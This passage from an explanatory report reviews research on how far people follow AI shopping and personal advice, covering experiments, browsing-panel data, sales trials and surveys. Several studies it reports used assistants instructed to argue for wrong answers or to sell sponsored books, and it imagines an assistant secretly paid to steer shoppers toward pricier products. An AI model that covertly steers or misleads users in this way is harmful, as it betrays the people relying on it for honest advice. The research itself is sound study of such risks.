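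Each participant then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The main result is the switch fraction for that fifth question, which is the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer.

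The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest test. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer regardless of how accurate it had been before. Only half the students had learned the correct answer after each conversation. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer.

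| Form of the advice | Record on the first four questions | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% and the helpful one persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

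The 67% result is worrying as well as encouraging, because those students had learned to trust a reliable assistant, which then persuaded two in three of them to abandon a correct answer. An adviser's record is a guide to its next piece of advice only if the adviser has not changed. A shopping assistant with a year of good recommendations could start taking payment from a manufacturer, and a shopper relying on its record would be slow to notice.

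The two earlier experiments, which had no hints and ended on the question each student was least sure about, showed the same pattern, but more students switched. With feedback, 95% switched after the assistant had been right four times in a row, and 61% after it had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the assistant's record made almost no difference.

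The students without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, assistants that disagreed with a student persuaded the student 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when they argued for the wrong one. But students who rejected a false claim did not then doubt the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

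People also resisted false arguments more than true ones only when they were confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not have affected the result. Among people who were 50% confident, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive. At 90% confidence, true arguments had an advantage of around 17 points. A one-line hint produced no such advantage, so hearing an argument for an answer seems to help people who already know something about the subject.

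Shoppers tend to ask for advice when they are not confident. A shopper who doesn't know which headphones suit a train journey resembles a student who was 50% confident in an answer, and good and bad arguments persuaded those students equally well. Confidence isn't a reliable defence against bad advice either, since 45% of the answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves experts in a subject resisted persuasion no better than others, but people who enjoy thinking hard resisted it modestly better.

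In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online received feedback and talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, though these figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. On the last question, 90% of people switched when the AI had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. The drop for an AI that had made mistakes is similar to the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues observed after people saw an algorithm err.

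When people first disagreed with an adviser that had no record yet, they followed the AI 83% of the time and human advisers 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and then falls. If so, a new shopping assistant would have more influence than its record justified until customers caught it making a mistake.

When people did notice that the assistant was wrong, they could not tell why. In the first experiment, someone had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead students. Students who had used it rated the chance of this at 5.9 out of 7 and the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7. If Nora finds that an assistant has recommended an overpriced pair, she may be just as unsure whether it had bad information or was instructed to favor the seller.

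None of these conversations was about a purchase. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and five short conversations in one session are a poor substitute for months of use. Few purchase questions are like the sourdough question, on which the assistant defending the wrong answer gave up in 54% of conversations because the sum is easy to check and the wrong answer is hard to defend. An assistant arguing for the more expensive of two decent pairs of headphones would not usually give up that way.

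### Why shoppers seldom get feedback

In these experiments, people followed good advice more than bad because they got always-correct feedback immediately after every question. Shoppers rarely get such feedback because, like Nora with the $90 headphones, they never try the product they turned down.

Satisfied buyers will tend to credit the adviser, whether or not the other product was better. An investor who puts 100 units per period into index fund A, for example, ends up with about 2% less than she would have had with fund B, but the index moves by 10% or 30% each period. Her balance has probably grown, and she can't tell from it that the chatbot cost her money.

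Jones and colleagues add further reasons why feedback is rare outside the laboratory. People ask about what they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. Results may arrive long after the advice, and a disappointing result can have many causes. A laptop that feels slow after two years may have been a bad recommendation, or it may have too many programs running.

The exceptions are plain errors of fact. If Nora's headphones won't connect to her phone, she learns within minutes that the assistant was wrong about compatibility. Shoppers can learn to distrust an assistant that invents specifications, but not one that always steers them towards the more expensive product using only true statements. The persuading chatbots in the e-book study by Salvi and colleagues were mostly of the second kind, since they rarely made false claims about the books they were selling.

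### When a shopping assistant is caught out

Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest, with Hafiz Muhammad Junaid and Aseel Smerat, studied what happens after AI gives shoppers false information. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* in August 2026, and *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it. They first interviewed 25 people in 15 European countries who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then showed 590 consumers from the same countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant made either an accurate product recommendation or one containing invented information.

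People who read the inaccurate version scored an average of 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant fell short of their expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate version. People who felt more let down reported more scepticism and checking, thought the assistant less competent, and adjusted their trust in it. Those who adjusted their trust more had weaker intentions to buy the product or keep using the assistant, and were more willing to speak badly of it. The error had no significant direct effect on these intentions once the model included the change in trust.

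One interpretation is that an error reduces sales only to the extent that it reduces trust. The evidence for that sequence is weaker than the evidence for its first step. The researchers assigned the error at random, but not the scepticism or the loss of trust, and people who are already wary of AI might report all of these reactions together. Participants were also answering questions about an imagined purchase.

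The large gap in expectations also shows that readers generally recognised the bad recommendation as bad. The scenario had in effect given them the feedback that real shoppers usually lack. The study therefore measures how people react to an error they know about, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people may not react at all to an error nobody points out.

Shoppers who suspect that advice is wrong may follow it anyway, like the students who rated the unhelpful assistant as unreliable but still took its advice. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed research on false information from AI advisers. According to a summary by Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works, they argue that researchers often confuse three things: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. A survey that records only suspicion can't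 show whether the person checked the answer or what they bought.

Checking other information may not correct a false impression either. In the two preregistered studies in *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 and 242 people chose a medication after reading standard information about it and then an AI reply with false claims of varying severity. In the first study, stronger falsehoods changed how people understood one of the risks, even though they had also read the standard information. A shopper who reads the manufacturer's specifications and then an assistant's confident summary could likewise combine the two and forget which claims came from which source.

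Shoppers who do find an error may also blame somebody else. Rithum, a company that sells software to retailers, surveyed 1,046 online shoppers in the United States and Britain. *New Rithum research* (Briggs, 2026) reports that 58% said they blame the retailer or brand when an AI recommendation contains wrong product information, and 16% said they would avoid the product altogether. A vendor's survey of what people say they would do is not strong evidence. But if the answers are roughly right, a brand can lose a customer because of an AI assistant's mistake while the customer keeps taking the assistant's advice.

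## Do people act on AI shopping advice outside experiments?

Participants in an experiment have to read the advice and choose something, but a shopper at home can close the chat and buy nothing, buy next month, or buy from a shop across town. Companies own most of the records that show what shoppers do next.

### From the answer to the product page

*Straight to the Product*, by Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai, uses web browsing records and ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok conversations from a panel of people who had agreed to share them. Both work for Scrunch AI, which sells measurements of how AI assistants affect consumers. They compute their measure, product follow-through, in several steps.

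For each person and each of twenty large online retailers, the researchers found the first answer that named the retailer. A language model sorted these answers by whether they named a specific product there, suggested the store in general or only mentioned it. The main analysis kept only cases in which the assistant brought up the store before the person did and the person had not visited it in the past week. For each answer that named a specific product, the model also checked whether the person opened that product's page at that store within 24 hours. A different colour or size counted as a match, but a similar product did not.

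Between July and October 2026, people opened the product's page after 2.07 of every 100 AI answers that named a product. The researchers compared this with the same person's visits to the same store 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer, which averaged 0.02 per 100. The increase was about 2 percentage points, and it was 2.2 points in a separate period from February to June.

The comparison with earlier weeks accounts for habits, such as Nora browsing the same store every Saturday. It accounts less well for what she wants now, because she probably wasn't looking for headphones three weeks ago. She would hardly ever have opened that page then, whether or not the assistant influences her now, so the hundredfold increase overstates its influence.

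The second comparison swaps answers between shoppers. Among days when a shopper opened at least one product page at the named store, 44% included a page showing a product from the shopper's own answer. The researchers then replaced each answer with one that someone else had received about the same store, in the same month and country, for the same category and kind of request. The language model, which was not told whose answer it had, found a match on only 1.5% of days. The original matches were therefore not just a result of shoppers looking at popular products.

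After 1,000 answers that named a specific product, shoppers opened some product page at the store in about 47 cases, and in about 21 of those they looked at the named product. The 2.07% is the share of all the answers, and the 44% is the share of the 47 cases.

Swapping the answers does not rule out that shoppers would have found the same products without the assistant. If Nora asks for light headphones under $150 that block out train noise, an ordinary search might lead her to the same pair the assistant names, while a stranger's answer suits the stranger's needs. Some of the data count against this explanation. Shoppers had named only 8% of the matched products themselves earlier in the conversation, and without those the rise was still 1.9 points. Visits to the product also did not rise at other times when the same person was equally active online but had received no such answer. But as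 Iannelli and Ai acknowledge, only an experiment that randomised which of several suitable products the assistant names could show how much of the follow-through is deference.

The panel records visits but not purchases. Scrunch AI also withholds the panel's size as commercially sensitive, and the company benefits if retailers believe that assistants influence shoppers in ways their own statistics miss. However, the researchers committed to a plan for the core analyses of the earlier period before extracting its data, and they had a human reader check the language model's work. The reader confirmed 93% of the product matches after an answer and 54% of the few matches in earlier weeks. Correcting for these errors barely changed the result.

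### Searching for a recommended brand

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, had already studied brands instead of individual products. They looked at people whom ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini had recommended a brand to, and who had shown no recent interest in it: no searches for it, no visits to its website and no views of its products at retailers. They compared the week after the recommendation with weeks starting 14, 21 and 28 days before it:

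| What people did within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise | Rise after a neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Viewed the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

A simpler analysis that counted every mention of a brand would overstate the assistant's effect, because it would include visits the assistant did not cause. Someone who asks how to manage a Netflix download already uses Netflix and will probably visit its website that week anyway. Across all mentions, visits to the brand's own website rose by 2.37 points, but they were already 1.68 points above their usual level in the three days before the assistant named the brand. After subtracting this earlier rise and the small change for similar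 brands that the answer did not name, Iannelli and Ai attribute about 0.5 points to the mention. For retailer pages, the same adjustment reduces the rise from 0.52 points to about 0.1.

A real recommendation has a larger effect on somebody new to the brand than these corrected averages suggest, because the averages include many passing mentions. The effect also seems specific to the brand. After the same answers, searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.4 points, but searches for competing brands that the assistant had not named rose by only 0.6. A shopper who just wanted to buy a running watch would have searched for several brands.

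Searches rose by 6.6 points when the recommendation came from ChatGPT and by 1.5 points when it came from Gemini. But the difference was not statistically significant among people who used both assistants, so it probably reflects who uses each one. ChatGPT's users were about twice as likely as Gemini's to click on any link in a conversation. Differences between users may also explain why the later study found that product follow-through rose by 2.2 points after ChatGPT answers and 1.0 after Gemini answers.

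### Sales through ChatGPT links

Purchase data exist for shoppers who click a link in an AI assistant's answer. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) analysed Google Analytics records from 973 online shops, covering August 2024 to early August 2025. ChatGPT links brought these shops 4.9 million visits and 50,251 sales, so about 1% of the visits ended in a purchase. The sales were worth $7.0 million, about 0.03% of the shops' revenue.

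After adjusting for the shop, the month and the device, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media advertisements, but less likely than visitors from any other source. Visitors from ordinary search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT. But in complex categories, such as vehicles and finance, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than those from ordinary search. This fits the idea that assistants help more when there is a lot to compare, though what counts as a sale may also differ between categories.

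These records assign each sale to the last link the shopper clicked, so they leave out much of an assistant's influence. In the panel, 11% of visits that followed a recommendation came through the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. If Nora reads about headphones in a chat, then finds them through a search engine and buys them, the shop credits the sale to the search engine. Multiplying ChatGPT's share of revenue by nine to allow for this would still give only about 0.3%. This is a rough guess because it combines data from two different sets of shops, and the sales data are more than a year old.

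A sale also doesn't show that the customer followed advice, because she may have clicked through to the shop and bought something else. The data come from Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser.

### What happens when a shop adds an assistant

Retailers can measure an assistant's effect on sales directly with a randomised trial. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports one at a large cross-border shopping platform. In September and October 2023, 44,614 customers contacted the platform with a question before buying. Two thirds of them reached a chatbot, and the others got the platform's usual automatic message that no customer service was available.

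Customers who reached the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average. About 6.0% of the control group bought something, and the chatbot raised this by 1.3 percentage points. Buyers did not spend significantly more per person, so the gain came from more people buying. Buyers in the chatbot group returned products about as often as those in the control group and gave slightly better ratings, which suggests that the chatbot did not lead many people to buy things they regretted. Returns are an imperfect test, though, because sending a cheap item back abroad may not be worth the trouble.

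The control group may have bought less because the automatic message annoyed them. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff and found that it performed about as well as they did. Customers served by the chatbot, with a human taking over when needed, spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, but this result is less certain.

The platform did not share the conversations, so nobody can tell how much of the 16.3% is deference to a recommendation. A customer who has already picked a kettle may only want to know whether it works on British voltage. If the chatbot's answer is yes and she buys it, the shop gains a sale even though the chatbot did not recommend the kettle.

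Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a much larger trial of Javo, a sales assistant trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly gave 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites no assistant, Javo, or an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On twenty of the sites, some visitors got human staff instead. About 8% of visitors offered Javo sent it a message. Counting visitors who never opened the chat, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no assistant, and returns were no more frequent.

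Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and reports no independent statistical review or advance registration of the trial. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, so revenue with GPT-5.2 must have been roughly 6% lower than with no assistant. The two assistants looked identical until a visitor wrote to them, so the entire 16.9% difference must come from the 8% of visitors who did. Those visitors were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo. Unless they also placed larger orders, they would have to account for nearly four fifths of the shops' revenue.

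The trial at the shopping platform is therefore the better evidence that an assistant can increase sales. But it tested a 2023 chatbot on people who already had a question, so it provides little evidence of how a current assistant affects someone who is only browsing.

### Who asks the shop's assistant, and do they check?

Older customers were more likely than younger ones to use the AI assistant built into Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, although surveys suggest that younger shoppers use AI most. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied 31 million people who logged in during two weeks of July 2025. Only 6.1% had ever used the assistant. The share was 10.7% among people aged 50 or over and 4.6% among those under 24, and women used it slightly more than men. Perhaps older customers find it easier to describe a holiday in a sentence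 than to guess the right search terms.

Users of the assistant spent more than twice as long logged in as other customers. Yan and colleagues point out that these users may simply have had more chances to notice it. Comparing users with non-users would therefore not show the assistant's influence.

On Ctrip, many people combined the assistant with ordinary search. The researchers grouped each customer's activity into journeys, most of them spanning a few hours or days. Among journeys that included both chat and hotel search, 53% went back and forth between the two, 26% finished chatting before searching and 21% searched first. In 42% of all journeys with a chat, the customer never searched for a hotel. Of those, 18% ended in a booking, compared with 43% of the journeys that went back and forth. People who were serious about booking probably used both chat and search more, so the difference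 doesn't show that searching after a chat leads to a purchase. Going back and forth also doesn't prove that people were checking the advice, since some may have been looking up a hotel the assistant had named, and others may have asked it about a hotel they had found.

People in the American company's panel also kept shopping after an assistant recommended a product. They ran about as many web searches as usual on the day of the recommendation. When they reached the store after a recommendation, they looked at two or more products on 31.4% of visits, compared with 26.2% on their other visits.

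Rejections are harder to count, because a shopper who ignores a suggestion leaves no record of why. About 98% of answers naming a specific product were not followed by a visit to its page at that store within a day, but most of these are not rejections, since the shopper may have been curious, still undecided or already on another retailer's website.

Shoppers who did reach the store are more informative. People opened a product page there after 4.7 of every 100 answers, up from 1.5 in earlier weeks. Visits that included the named product account for about 2 points of that 3.2-point rise, so in roughly a third of the extra visits the shopper looked only at other products. This is the closest the panel comes to a rejection rate, and it covers only people who were interested enough to visit the store.

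### Letting an agent buy

Most people say they would not trust AI to pay for them, and actual payments suggest they are even more reluctant than they say. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in every 2,000.

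Buying by agent is growing quickly from this low level. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completes, from finding the product to paying for it, across the shops in the company's network. Agents completed 197 times as many of these orders over the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, versus $98 for purchases people made directly. People may be more willing to delegate expensive purchases, so this doesn't show that agents make people spend more.

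An order placed by an AI agent doesn't always mean the buyer deferred to it. Payment records don't show whether the agent chose the product or only ordered one the buyer had already picked.

### How 2% and 61% can both be true

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of readers with a persuading chatbot chose a promoted book, while only 2.07% of the panel's answers led to a visit to the named product. The two numbers count different things over different groups:

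| Source | Counted over | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Readers who talked to the persuading chatbot | Choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% |
| *Straight to the Product* | Answers that named a specific product | Opening its page at that store within a day | 2.07% |
| *Straight to the Product* | Days when the shopper opened a product page at that store | Opening the named product's page | 44% |
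| Kaiser and Schulze | Visits through a ChatGPT link | Buying anything | About 1% |
| Fang and colleagues | Customers who reached the chatbot with a question | Buying anything | About 7% |

Every reader in the e-book study had to choose a book, while the panel includes everyone who got a recommendation, including people who did not plan to buy soon or at all. The readers also saw five books at a time, one of them sponsored, and could not shop anywhere else. Nora can choose any headphones from any seller, and the panel records only whether she opens the recommended pair's page at the store the assistant named. Finally, the researchers told the persuading chatbot to sell, but they could not give the assistants in the panel that instruction.

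Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about headphones and 100 of them buy a pair that day. Fifty of those buyers choose the recommended pair because of the advice, but 30 of the 50 buy it in a physical shop or from another retailer, so only 20 open its page at the named store. Product follow-through is then 2% (20 of 1,000), even though the advice changed what half the buyers chose.

The same 2% could also come from 20 people who would have bought that pair anyway, in which case the advice changed nothing. A retailer can still use the 2% to estimate how many visitors to expect after a recommendation. The e-book study is more informative about how a biased assistant affects shoppers who are ready to buy, although its readers did not care much which book they got.

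## Do people defer less when more is at stake?

In most experiments so far, a bad choice cost people very little. Most of the e-book readers would have preferred a dollar to their book, and the worse index fund cost investors nine pence at most. If people defer less when a mistake is expensive, these results overstate how much an assistant could sway someone buying a car or a medicine.

Researchers use "stakes" to mean the price of a product, the harm a bad choice could do to the buyer's health, savings or safety, or the reward an experiment pays for a good answer. A decision can have high stakes in one sense and low stakes in another. A faulty $15 smoke alarm can do far more harm than an ugly $900 sofa, and a participant who earns ten cents for diagnosing an imaginary patient has only ten cents at stake, even if the illness is serious.

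### What checking is worth

A shopper gains from checking advice when:

chance that the advice is bad × loss if it is bad > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant recommends a 400-euro washing machine to Karl, and there is a 5% chance that it is useless to him and he loses the whole 400 euros. Checking the advice is worth up to 20 euros. For a 20-euro kettle with the same risk, checking is worth at most 1 euro. If Karl values his time at 12 euros an hour, he should be willing to spend up to 100 minutes checking the washing machine and up to five minutes checking the kettle.

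By this reasoning, people should defer less on expensive purchases if checking takes the same time. But expensive products are often more complicated, which makes checking slower. If a proper comparison of washing machines takes Karl two hours, it costs him 24 euros of his time, more than the 20 euros the comparison is worth to him. Reading a few kettle reviews takes him three minutes, or 60 cents. He would do best to check the kettle and follow the assistant's advice on the washing machine.

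The calculation also assumes that checking always exposes bad advice. If Karl would spot a bad washing machine only half the time, checking is worth 10 euros. If he doesn't understand the specifications, checking is worth nothing, whatever the machine's price, and a higher price may only make him want an adviser more.

### Serious consequences and the choice of adviser

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that could provide a service using either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%. Each student saw one of six services and earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost 40 cents on average. Three of the services could do serious harm if they failed: driving passengers, reading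 medical scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

The researchers expected students to choose the better option more often when more depended on it, but the students chose it less often. In the serious cases, 49% chose the humans, compared with 29% in the trivial ones.

The researchers acknowledge that the services differed in more than seriousness. People are used to computers forecasting the weather but not to computers judging criminal files, and some students may not have believed that the algorithm was better at both. The groups of services were also not cleanly separated by seriousness. Students rated the consequences of badly chosen recipes at 7.9 out of 10, not far below the 8.7 for criminal files.

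A second experiment avoided this problem by using a single task. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) had 150 students choose whether a company should follow a management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company, and half that a mistake could destroy it. The consultant was chosen by 17% of the low-stakes group and 31% of the high-stakes group. If the stakes made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

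The effect came entirely from the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the consultant rose from 12% to 36%. Among the other 51 students it fell, from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). That drop may be chance in so small a group, but it makes the overall result look less general. Students earned the same €1 for a success whether or not the decision was serious, so the serious consequences fell only on an imaginary company. Filiz and colleagues suggest repeating the test with higher pay for the serious decision.

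Even taken at face value, these results show only which adviser people prefer, because participants had to follow either a human or a machine and could not rely on their own judgement. If Nora were choosing a medicine instead of headphones, the results suggest that she would be more inclined to ask a pharmacist than a chatbot. They don't show whether she would follow the chatbot's advice if no pharmacist were available.

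### Paying people to be right

Experiments that change the reward address that question more directly, because participants see the AI's advice and can reject it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 114 people to find the true exit of large mazes, each with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a fifth of the time. A correct answer earned 1 cent in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents.

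The cost-of-checking formula explains why. With 50 cents at stake and a one-in-five chance that the AI was wrong, checking was worth about 10 cents. Participants' base pay came to 20 cents a minute, so they had reason to spend half a minute checking. With 1 cent at stake, checking was worth less than a second of their time. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. Difficulty therefore works against the effect of higher stakes, as it does for Karl with the washing machine.

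A larger set of experiments also let people decline to answer, much as a shopper can leave without buying. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They picked details that their AI model almost always got wrong, and only some participants could see the model's answers. In three of the experiments, a random half of participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

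| Experiment | Reward | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, advice on request | No | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| 843 people, advice on request | No | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| 853 people, advice shown automatically | No | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

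The reward made people rely on the AI a little less. They asked it about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the first experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. The reward also raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points when the AI was available. The advice was the same with and without the reward, so people must have overridden it more often.

Most of the deference remained, though. The shares in the table imply that, under the payment rule, people with access to the AI lost 36 to 39 cents on average, while those without it lost 3 to 8 cents. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. But the AI was nearly always wrong, which participants had no particular reason to expect, and ten cents is a small incentive. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody knows whether larger rewards would close more of the gap.

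*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that people accepted more of an AI's wrong advice when more was at stake. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer over each case. But when their own first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the typical participant in this group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

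The rewards should have discouraged people from simply copying the AI. In the high-stakes group, the larger bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%, so someone who always copied the AI, and so was right 70% of the time, would have earned no bonus. In the low-stakes group the cut-offs were 75% and 60%, so the same person would have kept part of the smaller bonus. Johnson changed the bonus, the accuracy cut-offs and the story together, in a small sample, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

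One possible reason for the conflict is that people could check the AI's answer in some tasks, such as by patiently tracing a path through a maze, but not in others. Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard to judge, so participants under pressure could not confirm their own diagnosis and relied on the AI, perhaps partly to share the responsibility. In Karl's calculation, more was at stake but checking still revealed little. If that is right, a higher price would make Nora more careful about whether the headphones connect to her phone, which she can look up, but might make her rely more on the assistant about which pair sounds better. Nobody has compared the two kinds of question within one experiment on stakes, so this remains a guess.

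The way an experiment pays participants may matter as well as the amount. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, a 2025 experiment with 180 participants, incentives that adapted during the task reduced over-reliance and improved results, while fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. Shoppers have no equivalent incentive, because their only payment for catching an assistant's mistake is the money they save.

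### Advice about health, work and relationships

Experiments with rewards of a few cents are weak evidence of how people treat advice on matters that affect their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship question of their own with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose conversations also contained suggestions.

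In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people were not much more cautious when their problems were more serious. The researchers measured severity by combining each person's own rating with a language model's. Reported advice-following was highest for moderately severe problems and lowest for the most severe, where it was still 62%. A language model also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised action was, and these ratings had no detectable relation to whether people said they followed the advice.

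The trial can't show how seriousness affects deference because it did not assign people to serious or trivial problems, which would have been hard to do ethically. People with grave problems may differ from others in how much they want to change and in what they ask for. Drastic advice was also rare. Only seven people were in the highest of the five stakes categories, and if the researchers' software flagged a message as harmful, they replaced it before participants saw it. The result covers mostly sensible and fairly cautious suggestions, which a careful person might well follow.

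Following advice was also self-reported. Someone who had already meant to see a physiotherapist could honestly say yes.

The advice on personal problems did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who had not, but so did people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

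### What shoppers say about expensive and risky purchases

Most shoppers say they would rely on AI alone only for small purchases. Business Journal Daily reports a 2026 survey by Product.ai, a company that studies online commerce, in which 42% of shoppers said the most they would spend on an AI recommendation without consulting another source was under $25. More than 60% gave a limit of $50 or less, and only 5% would go above $500. Among those who already used AI to research purchases, 86% said they checked its recommendations elsewhere before buying. In WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, a Product.ai executive says shoppers also double-check products that could affect their health or safety, such as skincare that might cause a rash.

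Possible harm seems to matter more than price in a survey by Envision Horizons, described in EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*. About 37% of consumers were comfortable buying household items mainly on an AI recommendation. The share was 33% for electronics, which usually cost far more, but only 5.8% for baby products. YouGov found a similar pattern among 1,414 American adults in 2025. It found that 21% would consider using AI for electronics purchases, one of the highest shares for any category, compared with 19% for groceries and 9% for finances, the lowest share.

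Other surveys found shoppers much more willing to rely on AI. WKBW also reports an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 active AI users, 74% of whom trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. ASD Market Week's *New Trends in AI-Driven Shopping Behavior* reports that 64% of American and British shoppers aged 18 to 27 told Rithum, the retail software company, that they had bought something on an AI recommendation without consulting other sources. The Rithum figure is compatible with the 86%, since someone who usually checks may once have bought a phone case without checking, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether a survey asks what people usually do or what they have done at least once.

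People have the strongest reason to check advice about their health, but many don't ask a professional. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them may have had a trivial complaint, checked a medical website or ignored the AI altogether, so the 42% doesn't measure deference. Seeing a doctor is also an expensive way to check. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that, in the same poll, one in five of those who used AI for health gave the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason. For them, the stakes are high but checking is also expensive or difficult, so the formula can't show whether checking is worthwhile without knowing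 the amounts.

What shoppers do can be compared only roughly with what they say. In the browsing panel, people compared products at the store only somewhat more often after a recommendation than on other visits, a much smaller difference than we would expect if 86% verify. But people may check on other websites or in a shop, which the panel would not record as comparing products at that store. The average order completed by an AI agent is also large, which seems inconsistent with a stated $50 limit, but those orders come from the small minority already willing to use an agent.

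### Why the effect of price is still unknown

The evidence on price itself comes from comparing different studies, which cannot isolate the effect of the stakes. One chatbot, which tried to persuade people, strongly influenced their choice of a $7 e-book, while the chatbot in the experiment by Maier and colleagues had no detectable effect on how people divided £97. These results are consistent with people deferring less when more money is involved, but the chatbots' goals and the firmness of people's preferences also differed, and either difference alone could explain the gap.

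Changing only the price of a product would not fully isolate the effect of the stakes, because buyers often take a high price as a sign of quality. A cleaner experiment would keep the product, the price and the chatbot's advice the same, and vary whether the buyer can return the product. Someone who follows bad advice and buys $140 headphones would only have to mail them back if they can be returned for a full refund, but could lose the $140 if the sale is final.

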